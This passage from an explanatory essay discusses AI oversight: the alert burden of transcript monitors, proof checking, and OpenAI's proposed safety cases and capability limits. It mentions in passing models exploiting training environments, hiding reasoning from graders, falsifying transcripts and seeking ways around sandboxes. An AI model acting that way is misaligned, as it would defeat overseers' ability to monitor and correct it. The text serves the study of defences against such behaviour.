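Inspecting the process takes more work with every extra agent and every extra day of searching, while the work of checking a proof depends only on the finished proof. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20 percent to the computing used to run the monitored models. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a warning of a serious security violation is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

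A sensitive monitor can easily produce more alerts than people can handle. Suppose 1 in 10,000 agent runs involves serious misconduct, and a monitor flags 90 percent of those runs but also 1 percent of the rest. In a million runs, it will correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag about 10,000, so fewer than 1 in 100 alerts will point to serious misconduct. Staff can have another AI sort the alerts, but then they depend on that AI's judgment, as METR's investigators did. If a kernel rejects a valid proof, the overseer loses some time, but nobody has to stop a training run while they find out why.

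More capable systems can make both proof checking and transcript monitoring less reliable. If a better prover defeats a proof checker, developers can repair the checker and overseers can then recheck their stored proofs. Overseers can also reread old transcripts with a better monitor, but it may not be able to recover a model's reason for an action if the model never wrote that reason down.

### Safety cases for training

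OpenAI responded to the incidents of 2026 by proposing that developers combine different kinds of evidence in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. OpenAI's guidelines, published at the end of September, apply them earlier, to the reinforcement learning stage of training. An unsafe model can do damage before anyone decides to release it, as the Hugging Face attack showed.

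The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes OpenAI's proposal to train a model to behave as intended, contain it and monitor it. Developers would use AI agents and people to clean up the training tasks, and would penalize attempts to exploit the training environment. Automated graders would not see the model's chain of thought, so that training doesn't teach the model to hide things there. Developers would store transcripts where agents can't alter them. They would have partly trained versions of the model attack the sandbox to find weaknesses, and a live monitor could pause a run automatically.

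Several of these measures address problems that METR found. Cleaning up the tasks could remove impossible ones, and protected storage would make transcripts harder to falsify later. A proof could also support parts of the argument, such as the claim that a sandbox's rules never permit an internet connection, but it could not establish that the model won't look for a way around the sandbox.

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines don't cover the use of a model after training. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator Zvi wasn't sure the proposal would be enough but thought it would be far better than current practice if OpenAI fully carried it out. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced safety cases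 by 18 November. It now thinks developers should train frontier models without live internet access, and it relies on several layers of protection in case one fails.

On 30 November OpenAI went further and proposed limits on how far AI systems may surpass human abilities. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Pachocki admits perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published values come from internal code, and outsiders can't verify them.
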